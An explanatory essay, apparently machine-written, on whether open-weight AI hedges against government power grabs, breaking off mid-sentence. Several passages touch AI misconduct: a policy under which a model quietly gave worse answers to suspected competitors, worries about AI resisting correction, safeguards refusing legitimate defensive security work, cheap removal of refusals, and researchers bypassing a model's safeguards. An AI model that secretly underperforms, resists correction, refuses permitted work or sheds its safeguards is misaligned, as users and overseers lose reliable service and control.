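# Decentralized access to AI as a hedge against state power grabs

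## Open models, closed models and what counts as a state power grab

Decentralized access to AI means that many people and organisations hold capable AI systems and can run them without asking a company or a government. Some open-source advocates and civil libertarians value it as a hedge against a state power grab, in which officials of their own government use AI to escape the limits that law, elections and the need for other people's cooperation place on them. Critics answer that wide access also helps criminals, and that a state would still have bigger computers and the police.

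In *Open vs. Closed*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) asks whether language models will be a centralizing technology, like nuclear power, or a more democratic one, like solar power. He says the answer depends on how many people can train new models, how practical it is to run models on local hardware, and how well open models compete with closed ones.

### Weights, training and copying

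An AI model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text or images as numbers, passes them through many layers of simple calculations, and produces a prediction, which software turns into an answer, code or an action. The model's weights are the learned numbers that set how strongly each step affects the next. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.

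Training is the search for good values for those numbers. The developer shows the model an example, measures how wrong its prediction was, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text and other data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then rewards the answers that the developer wants and penalises the others. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests during this second stage, and this training and the filters placed around the model make up its safeguards. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it for compute, meaning the chips and the processing they do.

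Inference is running a finished model to get answers or actions, without changing its weights. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, though models that write out long chains of reasoning before replying use much more than those that reply at once. Some models are small enough to run on a personal device, but the largest need specialised hardware.

Copying a model costs even less, because its weights are a file. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) lists the file for Kimi K3 at 1.56 terabytes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Downloading it takes about 21 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data centre. The copy is identical to the original, so whoever receives it gets the result of the whole training run for the price of storage.

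This also makes leaks hard to undo. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to selected researchers, under a restrictive licence. Somebody leaked them, and they spread widely despite Meta's takedown requests.

### Using a model, holding it and building the next one

Arguments about "access to AI" often run together three things that give a person very different degrees of independence.

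Most people use a model through a company's service, either by typing into an app or through software that sends requests to the company's servers, and the model's weights stay on those servers. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), this lets the developer check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce its terms, and change or withdraw the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the service, which means training it a little further on a small set of chosen examples. Even then, the customer's data is on the company's servers and the company decides which adjustments to allow.

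OpenAI has less control over models whose weights anyone can download. People were downloading one of these, gpt-oss-120b, more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If it had shown the same fault as GPT-4o, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have changed the copies people already had. Anyone with the weights can switch off any filters that came with the model and fine-tune it as they like, including to remove its refusals. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, put the cost of removing such safeguards at under $200. A local model is a downloaded model that someone runs on hardware they control. Someone who downloads the weights but rents the chips still depends on the chips' owner for access to them.

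Someone who holds a model's weights still cannot build its successor. Nobel and colleagues say that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have started from the weights of Llama 2 and arrived at something like the much better Llama 3, because Meta kept the training data to itself. Training compresses that data into the weights and discards much of it, so nobody can recover the data exactly from the weights. Without the data, an outsider can adjust the model but cannot retrain it from the beginning or move it to a different underlying design.

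The missing data is only part of the obstacle, however. The Chinese company DeepSeek built models close to the frontier (the most capable models that exist at a given time, released or not) even though its American rivals published none of their training data. It had its own data, chips and skilled researchers. An ordinary person who downloads a model's weights usually has none of these, and chips are the hardest to get. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States alone hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity.

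Distillation is a partial way around this, in which a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples, and that the method works even when the stronger model is available only through a service. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot by itself produce a model beyond the frontier. A citizen can keep a downloaded model indefinitely, but it will fall behind as the best models elsewhere improve.

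### From closed to fully open

Openness comes in degrees. A developer can publish or withhold the training data, code, weights and documentation separately, and can release each under a permissive or restrictive licence. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, beginning with models that no outsider can use. Three broad categories are enough for the question of state power.

| Category | What outsiders receive | Example in late 2026 |
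|---|---|---|
| Closed | Use of the model through a service that the developer can watch or withdraw | Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic |
| Open-weight | The weights, to download, run and modify | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI |
| Fully open | The weights, with the data and code needed to repeat the training | Apertus 1.5, from a group of Swiss public institutions |

A model can move down this table but not back up. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available through Moonshot's own service on 23 October 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and was a closed model for twelve days, until Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. If Moonshot shut down its service, the downloaded copies would still work.

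Open-weight models are often called "open source", which overstates what their developers have released. In August 2026 the software foundation Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none came with the information about training data that it requires (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Licences can also restrict use. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, for example, barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model without separate permission. Such conditions matter to companies that take legal advice, but they do little to stop someone who already has the weights and is willing to break the licence.

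By Stanley's test, a model is fully open if another researcher could use the same data and recipe to produce more or less the same model. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* is meant to pass this test. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the supercomputing centre CSCS publish its training data, code and methods along with the weights. On 30 November 2026 the American research institute Ai2 released a set of small models with their code and copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, so that researchers can see when an ability appeared, which they cannot do with the final weights alone.

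At present, models this transparent are relatively small. Apertus comes in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and the larger is one-fortieth the size of Kimi K3. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but with a gap that wide, people who want the strongest model they can download will end up with one whose training they cannot inspect. Even with a published recipe, anyone who wants to train a model still has to obtain the chips.

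### What counts as a state power grab

In a state power grab, officials use government office or force to gain or keep power beyond lawful limits and accountability. These officials can be generals and police chiefs as well as presidents and ministers. A harsh or unpopular policy is not a power grab as long as courts can strike it down and voters can remove the people responsible.

The clearest form of state power grab is a coup, in which officials or military commanders take over the state by force or the threat of it. Myanmar's generals did this in February 2021, when they detained the country's elected leaders on the morning a new parliament was due to meet.

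An elected government can also grab power gradually, by dismantling the checks on itself while still holding elections. After 2010, Hungary's governing party used its two-thirds majority in parliament to pass a new constitution and narrow the constitutional court's powers. Steps like these can each have a legal basis, so it is hard to say when the government crossed the line. In such cases, whether anyone can still hold the government to account is a more useful test than whether it broke a law.

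An established autocracy has few checks left to remove, so a power grab there means tightening control by closing off the remaining ways in which subjects could organise, learn what the government is doing or replace its leaders. In 2018, for example, China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, again by lawful amendment. It is harder to say whether wide access to AI could help people under such a government than whether it could help people who still have courts and newspapers, and evidence about one setting may not apply to the other.

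Rulers have depended on other people to carry out their orders. A general planning a coup needs obedient soldiers, and a president who defies the courts needs compliant civil servants. In an interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to …* (Wiblin, 2025), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence by replacing people in the military and the economy. He describes military coups, elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances, and private groups that build AI-controlled armed forces. In the last case a private group would seize power rather than the state, so keeping AI out of a government's sole control would be poorly suited to preventing it.

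### Government monopoly and corporate concentration

Advocates of open models worry about two kinds of concentration, which call for different remedies. Under a government monopoly on AI, the state and its chosen contractors would have AI abilities that citizens, courts, journalists and opposition parties lacked and could not soon obtain. Under corporate concentration, a few companies own the best models. They can overcharge and slant their models' answers, but they have no police, and they compete with one another and sell to the public.

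Closed models bear on state power grabs because a state can compel the companies that control them. The US Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to direct industry in wartime, and in October 2023 President Biden invoked it to make AI developers report their largest training runs and safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Requiring a report is much less drastic than seizing a model, and it remains unsettled how far such powers would reach if a government wanted sole use of one. But a government has fewer companies to pressure when only a few hold the best models.

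Pressure of this kind can also shape the model itself. Users soon found that DeepSeek's models censored subjects the Chinese government wants to suppress, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Because the weights were public, the American search company Perplexity could fine-tune a version of the R1 model to remove the censorship, which nobody outside the developer could attempt with a closed model. Stanley is unsure how thorough such repairs are, since a developer can also leave disfavoured material out of the original training data, which is harder to fix afterwards.

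An AI company's location determines which government can pressure it. As of early December 2026, closed American models lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first among publicly available models, and the companies may have stronger models that they have not released. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind. Raschka estimates that the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails by about three months. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is further behind and became available for download only on 1 December. The US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. For now, an American who wants the most capable model that no American company can withdraw will therefore have to download it from a Chinese developer, along with anything the Chinese government had that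 developer put in.

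## The argument for wide access, premise by premise

The case for wide access as a hedge against state power grabs rests on five premises, which its advocates seldom state together:

1. Governments may abuse AI. Sooner or later some officials will try to use it to gain or keep power beyond lawful limits.
2. A monopoly on AI would make the abuse far harder to resist. Courts, journalists, opposition parties and ordinary citizens could not match officials who had capable AI to themselves.
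3. Wide access prevents the monopoly or blunts it.
4. The access must exist before the abuse begins, because a government that is already seizing power will try to keep the technology from its opponents.
5. The cost in misuse is bearable. Criminals and careless developers will have the same models as everyone else, but they will do less harm than an unchecked government would.

Few people dispute that governments may abuse AI, and a hedge can be worthwhile even if the abuse is unlikely. Critics contest the argument's other premises. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), doubts that a monopoly would be so terrible and denies that misuse under wide access would be bearable. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper, says it might be prudent to delay open release of dangerous models until it is shown to be safe, which conflicts with the premise that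 people need access in advance. Even advocates have doubts about whether wide access would blunt a monopoly. Jay Stanley, in *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (2025), accepts that AI will centralise power to the extent that people need a data centre to run the models they want.

### Cheap weapons and costly ones

The idea is older than AI. In October 1945, about ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell asked in *You and the Atom Bomb* how difficult atomic bombs were to make. He proposed a general rule that despots tend to prosper when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that the common people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as the first kind of weapon, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as the second.

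Orwell's evidence was a short history of firearms. He credited the success of the American and French revolutions to the musket, which was effective and simple enough to make almost anywhere. The rifle that followed was more complicated, but scores of countries could produce it and it was easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgars and Abyssinians could still fight for their independence. He thought every later advance favoured the state. By 1945, only three countries could still wage war on a grand scale. He expected the atomic bomb to leave two or three superstates that would spare one another and threaten people who could not retaliate.

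Orwell allowed for exceptions, and gunpowder is a mixed case, since kings used cannon and standing armies to subdue their nobles long before revolutionaries used muskets. He also wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". He granted that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state or plunged the world back into barbarism. He did not say which was likelier, so his essay does not support the premise that misuse is bearable.

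The analogy between rifles and AI fails because AI's power grows with the hardware behind the model. A soldier with a rifle is not much more dangerous than a farmer with one, so it matters that a population outnumbers its army. But suppose that a citizen's computer can run one copy of a model and a ministry's data centre can run 100,000. The weights cost both of them nothing, but the ministry can read a whole city's messages while the citizen works through a box of documents. The ministry can also let each copy reason for longer, which tends to improve the answers, and it may be able to train a better model. Weights are easier to smuggle than rifles, but the machines that get the most out of them are expensive, like Orwell's battleships.

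This weakens the argument most where citizens would have to match the state's effort, for example by finding and answering propaganda as fast as officials produce it. It matters less where a person needs only one good copy of a model, for example to understand a new emergency decree or translate a leaflet.

### How far a technology decides who rules

Orwell took it for granted that a tool can favour one form of rule over another. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished two versions of this idea. In the strong version, a technology cannot work without particular social arrangements. His clearest example is the atom bomb, which any state, democratic or not, has to keep under a rigid chain of command. In the weaker version, a technology suits certain arrangements but does not require them. For example, advocates of solar power argued that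 it suits democracy because communities can build it in small, scattered units that they understand and control.

The argument for wide access can use only the weaker version of its premise, that publishing a model's weights makes it possible for power to spread. Publishing doesn't guarantee that power will spread, because the same model runs on a dissident's laptop and in a police data centre.

Winner also observed that a society has the most freedom to shape a technology when it first introduces it, before money, equipment and habit fix the choice. That supports the premise that access has to come early. But his discussion of proposals to run nuclear reactors on recycled plutonium counts against wide access. If plutonium were in wide use, terrorists or criminals might steal some, and governments would have a reason to respond with background checks, wiretaps, informers and perhaps emergency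 measures under martial law. Winner cited a legal study by Russell Ayres, who expected growing pressure to remove the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

If open models proved dangerous in a similar way to plutonium, wide access could lead to the state power it is meant to guard against. The harm from misuse therefore includes what a frightened government does afterwards, as well as what happens to the victims. Plutonium is a physical substance that inspectors can look for, but a government trying to recover every copy of a model would have to search people's computers.

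### Many AIs or one

A group of researchers and investors launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit with wide access to AI as its purpose. OpenAI (2015) said it would treat AI as an extension of individual human wills, distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. The original wording was slightly more cautious, "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". It appears in the press release that Conn (2015) reprinted that day in *OpenAI Announced*, and in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

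Two of the founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained the reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy. Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread* reproduces an extract in which Musk said that many AIs are probably better than a few, and that each should work as an extension of its user, much as email and phone apps do. Levy asked whether this would arm a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He said nothing could counteract a single AI far stronger than everything else if it went wrong or a villain got hold of it.

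Altman used the spread of AI to support two premises, that no one would monopolize it and that misuse would be kept in check. The second holds only if defenders can keep up with attackers who have the same model. That may be true for some harms and not for others, which is why Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, later argued for developing defensive technologies first.

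The founders were thinking of a company as the potential monopolist, and Altman's example was Google. They considered states mainly as actors that might steal the technology. In *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), Musk told Altman that no company or small group should control advanced AI, partly because a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency might steal it.

Alexander replied within a week of the launch with a parable. In 1920, some well-meaning people fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a version that anybody can build from car parts and post the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but a small mistake in building the bomb destroys half the world, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

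Alexander described AI development as a race between Dr. Good, who tests a system until it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes unfinished work, Dr. Amoral can download it, skip the tests and win, so openness lets the most careless developer set the pace. This would be catastrophic if AI jumped from feeble to superhuman in perhaps a few weeks, a "hard takeoff", and if such an AI were hard to control and might resist correction. Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if progress was slow and control was easy. Progress has so far been closer to his slow case, with several companies near one another at the frontier and open-weight models not far behind, but control remains unsolved.

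His case against worrying about an AI monopoly is weaker when the monopolist would be a government. On whether one company might dominate AI, he noted that Microsoft had dominated computing until Apple and Google outcompeted it. On whether somebody might use AI to rival the state, he answered that the state would notice and step in. Both answers rely on the government, or on competition under its laws, to contain private power. His example of a government monopoly was the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons and, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly failed to press its advantage. But that is evidence about how a state treated other states. An American president could not easily have used the bomb against American courts or voters, but could use AI against them by having it read private messages or replace reluctant soldiers. Dr. Amoral, however, is equally dangerous whether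 openness prevents a monopoly by Google or by the Pentagon.

OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, soon accepted part of the objection. In a January 2016 email to the other founders, which Willison quotes, he wrote that publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware build an unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should become less open as AI drew nearer, and that "open" should mean that everyone benefits from the results. Access to the results is no hedge against the state, because it lasts only as long as the company is willing and free to provide it. But his warning also weakens the case for open release as a hedge, because a government is one of the few actors that could have that much hardware, and it can download the same weights as everyone else.

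The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander by arguing that the first human-level AI would depend on the scale of the computing resources behind it, and he campaigned against large, secret AI projects. If hardware is the limit, a lone Dr. Amoral is less of a threat, but wide access also does less to protect a lone citizen. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that AI safety researchers disagreed on the matter and that many people feared concentrating so much power in a few hands.

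### The full model and the restricted service

By 2023 the dispute had turned to legislation. The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for the most capable models, and possibly licences to develop them. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, and two academics had already argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. In July, Howard used that argument against the white paper in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023).

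Howard's argument starts from the fact that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee will therefore keep the full model inside a few companies and leave everyone else with a restricted service. Those with the full model can fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to build better models, so their lead grows. Anyone who wants power then has a reason to get access to a full model, by theft or bribery, by training their own, or by rising to the top of the company or the licensing board. Howard feared this would create a society of "haves" and "have-nots" that would be very hard to undo.

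This strengthens the premise about monopoly, because the danger no longer depends on the character of whoever holds the technology first. Even a well-meaning company or ministry accumulates power that its successors could seize. It also means that rules against misuse can create the monopoly.

Howard also saw a danger in enforcement. He quotes the researcher Yonadav Shavit, who wrote that enforcing such rules exhaustively through chips would mean policing citizens' use of their own computers, which Shavit considered highly unacceptable. Howard thought effective control would require such policing anyway. He feared the surveillance needed to stop a dangerous technology from spreading, while Winner feared the surveillance that follows when a dangerous material spreads. If AI becomes dangerous enough in private hands, both could be right, and a policy of openness would not avoid surveillance.

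Howard says that weights are so easy to steal and copy that restrictions are bound to fail, but if so, a monopoly could not last long either. He counts anyone who downloads stolen weights from a hackers' site among the "haves", so he is describing less a monopoly than a divide between people who obey the law and people who do not. That divide would still leave citizens in a poor position against their own government, because anyone with a capable model would be breaking the law and officials could prosecute them at will.

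His answer to misuse relies on most people using AI to create and protect, and on outside experts finding flaws that a company would miss. He would regulate harmful uses instead of the models, hold wrongdoers liable, and secure vulnerable equipment such as machines that print DNA. These measures would limit some of the damage, but he does not estimate how much would remain. Liability also does little to deter an attacker who does not expect to be caught or does not care.

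### Tank or musket

Stanley's four essays for the ACLU in August and September 2025 are the fullest attempt to apply Orwell's question to language models. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025) says that ChatGPT looked like a tank to him when it appeared in 2022, because only a few giant companies had the money, data and expertise to build something like it. By 2025 he saw reasons to hope that language models would turn out more like muskets.

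In his worst case, one or a handful of organisations control the models everybody uses. They could filter what people learn, plant biases too subtle to measure, keep scientific advances to themselves, record users' private questions and documents, and refuse some people access. He compares this refusal to that of credit card companies, which have blocked payments to journalists whom government officials disliked. In the better case, citizens and reporters could use small models on their own computers to search volumes of government records that nobody has time to read.

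Stanley also compares AI to the photocopier, which is a better fit than the musket. Soviet dissidents used photocopiers to distribute forbidden writing, and Daniel Ellsberg used one to leak the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. One machine was enough, however many the government owned. But manufacturers can build in markings that trace a page to a particular copier, so the way a tool is built can undo its advantage for free speech.

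The rest of the series takes his three tests in turn: training, local running and open models.

Stanley (2025), in *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, was cautiously hopeful about the cost of training. GPT-4 had reportedly cost more than $100 million to train and used 25,000 specialised chips. But he believed that the gains from ever-larger pre-training were levelling off, and DeepSeek had trained strong models for much less. Post-training cost tens of millions of dollars, which many more organisations could afford, and engineers were learning to train models across distant computers. He also saw obstacles in the private data that some companies hold, such as the X posts that Elon Musk's model Grok learns from, and in the rising cost of inference. A model compares every piece of its input text with every other piece, so doubling the length of the text roughly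 quadruples the computation for that step.

Frontier models have not become cheaper to train, despite hopes that they would. In July 2026, Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* put the full cost of training a new one in the billions of dollars. More organisations can build a good model than in 2022, but the best models, like the tanks in Orwell's argument, are still too expensive for all but a few to build.

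The prospects for running models locally are better. Stanley names four developments that would help: a plateau in the largest models, more efficient small ones, market demand for specialised models over large general ones, and demand for privacy. Models have already become more efficient, partly through quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Using 8 bits instead of 32, for example, cuts the memory needed to a quarter, often with little loss of quality. A "mixture of experts" model uses only part of its network at each step. DeepSeek's V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. By late 2024 an ordinary laptop could run models as powerful as GPT-4 had been.

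But the strongest open-weight models have also grown. Kimi K3 is more than four times the size of V3, and although its mixture-of-experts design reduces computation, the whole model must still be stored. A citizen with a laptop can therefore run a model that matches the frontier of a few years ago, but not today's best open-weight models.

Habit is another obstacle. Stanley quotes Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging service Signal, as saying that people do not want to run their own servers. Anyone can set up an email server, for example, but most people use Gmail. He calls the ability to leave an "escape valve", which is a fair description of a hedge, since a hedge can be valuable without daily use. Still, people who have never run a local model would have to learn how during a crisis, when downloads and hardware may be harder to get.

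Open models are doing well for now, since the best of them closely trail the best closed models. In his last essay, Stanley finds it hard to imagine any organisation or nation keeping a breakthrough to itself for very long. Researchers like to publish and get credit, and because California restricts non-compete clauses, they change employers often and take ideas with them. This argument is persuasive about companies in ordinary times, but a government could classify the research and forbid the staff to talk. A breakthrough also might not have to stay secret for long to be decisive, because soldiers can carry out a coup in a morning.

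The three tests are also connected. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so open models near the frontier exist only while one of those organisations chooses to release its weights.

### Fear of governments and fear of companies

Most of the writers in this tradition fear companies more than they fear the state. Nous Research, a developer of open models, wrote the clearest exception, *Open Source AI Ethics*, before the US election of November 2024. Nous asks readers on the left how they would feel about Donald Trump controlling powerful AI, and readers on the right how they would feel about Kamala Harris controlling it. Governments change, so anyone who entrusts AI to a government they like also entrusts it to the next one. Nous presents open models as a counterbalance to mass surveillance by both governments and corporations.

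Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, worries instead about a "permissioned frontier", where a handful of private companies decide who may do advanced research. His example is an Anthropic policy under which its model could quietly give worse answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. He wants a research commons with its own large-scale compute, funded partly by the public, though he does not support openness regardless of the consequences.

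In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (June 2026), Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu argue against what they call the duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI. They describe open models as the only counterweight for startups, schools and businesses that want an alternative. They discuss the government mainly as a body that might ban those models. The US government had just barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, and they mention this as a possible sign of more regulation to come. They don't draw a lesson from it about what a state can do to users of a closed service.

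Stanley and Howard fall between the two camps. Both write mostly about companies, but Stanley adds that big companies have historically accommodated authoritarian governments.

Measures to reduce corporate control of AI can increase the risk of a state power grab. A publicly funded commons would weaken companies' control over research, but the government that pays for the computers could withdraw them. Breaking up monopolies, as Alexander expected the state to do, takes a strong state. Competition among a dozen AI companies keeps prices down but offers little protection if one government can give orders to all of them. Evidence that open models help startups is therefore weak evidence that they would help citizens during a power grab.

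### Private use and the end of exclusive access

The premise that wide access "prevents the monopoly or blunts it" combines two claims about protection, and either could be true without the other.

One argument for wide access is that it lets people use AI privately. A person who runs a model on their own hardware leaves no record with a company, and no official can order a company to cut them off. A journalist could sort leaked files this way, and Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation makes the same argument for people living under dictatorships. The model only has to be good enough for the task. The argument depends mostly on whether people can get suitable hardware and use it without the police finding out.

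Wide access also protects society as a whole by ending exclusive access. If officials have no AI abilities that others lack, then opposition parties, courts, companies and foreign governments have a better chance of noticing a plot and countering it. The research group Forethought treats exclusive access as a central concern in its analysis of AI-enabled coups. This protection does not require households to run AI themselves, but some independent institutions must have models close to the frontier and enough compute to use them at scale.

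Open models' present lag of about three months would hardly affect the journalist with the leaked files, but an entire coup could take place in that time. A ban on home use could end the journalist's protection even if hospitals, universities and large companies kept running open models as strong as the government's.

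## Private use that a government cannot watch or switch off

A journalist with leaked files can ask a closed model about them through a company's service or ask a local model on a home computer. Using the service involves a bank, a network operator and an AI company, and a government can pressure each of them.

### The same question by two routes

| Stage | Closed service | Local model |
|---|---|---|
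| Getting access | The user opens an account and usually pays by card. Officials can tell the company or the bank to refuse. | The user downloads the weights once and needs a good enough computer. Officials can watch or block the download. |
| Asking | The question travels to the company's servers, where the company can read it. | The question stays on the computer, unless the model searches the web. |
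| Afterwards | The company may keep a log. Officials can demand it. | Any record is on the user's disk. Officials have to seize or infect the computer. |
| Asking again next month | The company can change or withdraw the model. Officials can order it to. | The copy works for as long as the computer does. |

Gladstein (2026) points out in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that closed services generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which shuts out billions of people. A card also ties the account to a name. Alex Gladstein, who wrote the essay for the Journal of Democracy in November, is chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation, a non-profit that supports dissidents in closed societies.

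Companies often have good reasons to keep logs. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps customers' data from that model for 30 days to study "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. But officials can demand a log whatever the company's reason for keeping it. Gladstein notes that AI companies comply with government requests to stay in business in some countries, and that spies or rogue employees could also steal the records. Some information reaches officials without a demand. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant patterns of misuse. This gives officials a regular channel to the people who study the logs, though reporting such patterns is much less intrusive than handing over a journalist's conversations.

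An autocracy can require providers to keep these records. The Human Rights Foundation's newsletter reported in summer 2026 that China was drafting rules for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as writing software or filling in forms. The rules might require providers to give each agent a digital identity, record what it does, monitor it live and shut it down if its activity looks abnormal.

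Running a model locally has weak points too. A network operator can see that someone has fetched many gigabytes from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, even if encryption hides which file it was. The journalist can avoid this by copying the weights from a colleague's drive. She can then disconnect the computer, so officials would have to come to her to read her questions. If they seize the machine and make her unlock it, they will find the leaked files and the saved conversations in one place. Running the model locally also doesn't stop spyware on the computer from reading the screen while she types.

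Local use still makes surveillance harder. One order to a company can cover thousands of customers, but police have to seize or infect computers one at a time. Local use therefore protects better against a government that wants to watch everybody than against one that already suspects a particular journalist.

Web searches can also reveal a user's question. In *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, Lee (2026) asked a chatbot running an open-weight model to find public projects based on a leaked database of 41,000 US Department of Homeland Security employees. The chatbot ran a series of web searches before answering. The search engine receives such queries even if the model itself is private. Agents bring a further risk because they can run programs on the user's computer. Lee warns that an agent may delete files, share data or make the computer less secure, and suggests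 running it in an isolated virtual machine that holds only the files it needs.

### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its strongest model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to immediately cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

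The government was worried about hacking. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, and its tests supported this. One of those models was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order could not restrict.

The government could act so fast because the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model remotely counts as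 an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

The order came during a dispute between Anthropic and the government. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein wrote that to the company, the order could look like an overreaction or, at worst, part of a vindictive campaign. Whichever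 view is right, hundreds of millions of users had no part in the dispute.

Access came back in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable back the next day. For several days, the only customers using either version were organisations the government had approved. In a power grab, officials could use a similar list of approved users to keep a model for their allies.

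The episode was much milder than a power grab. It lasted under three weeks, and Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models kept working, so nobody lost AI altogether. Export law also gives officials power over dealings with foreigners, so a president who wanted to cut off domestic opponents would need another authority or have to ignore the law. But one letter on a Friday afternoon was enough to remove the most capable public model worldwide within hours. Because so few companies are at the frontier, a government would need only a few more letters to remove their models too.

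An industry source told Axios that foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the US government could disable it. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 13 June and cited the ban as proof that American models were unreliable. Its shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*.

A closed model's safeguards can also block legitimate work without any order to cut off access. That summer, attackers used OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face's network. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, their safeguards blocked its queries because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and used it to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. A journalist trying to understand the spyware on a source's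 phone could face the same refusals.

### What fits on a laptop

Anthropic's customers could not have kept a copy of Fable. Anyone can keep a copy of Kimi K3, but running it is another matter. To answer at a reasonable speed, a computer needs to hold all the weights in memory. The memory required, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits used for each, divided by eight. At 4 bits per weight, which is about as far as people usually compress a model before its answers suffer noticeably:

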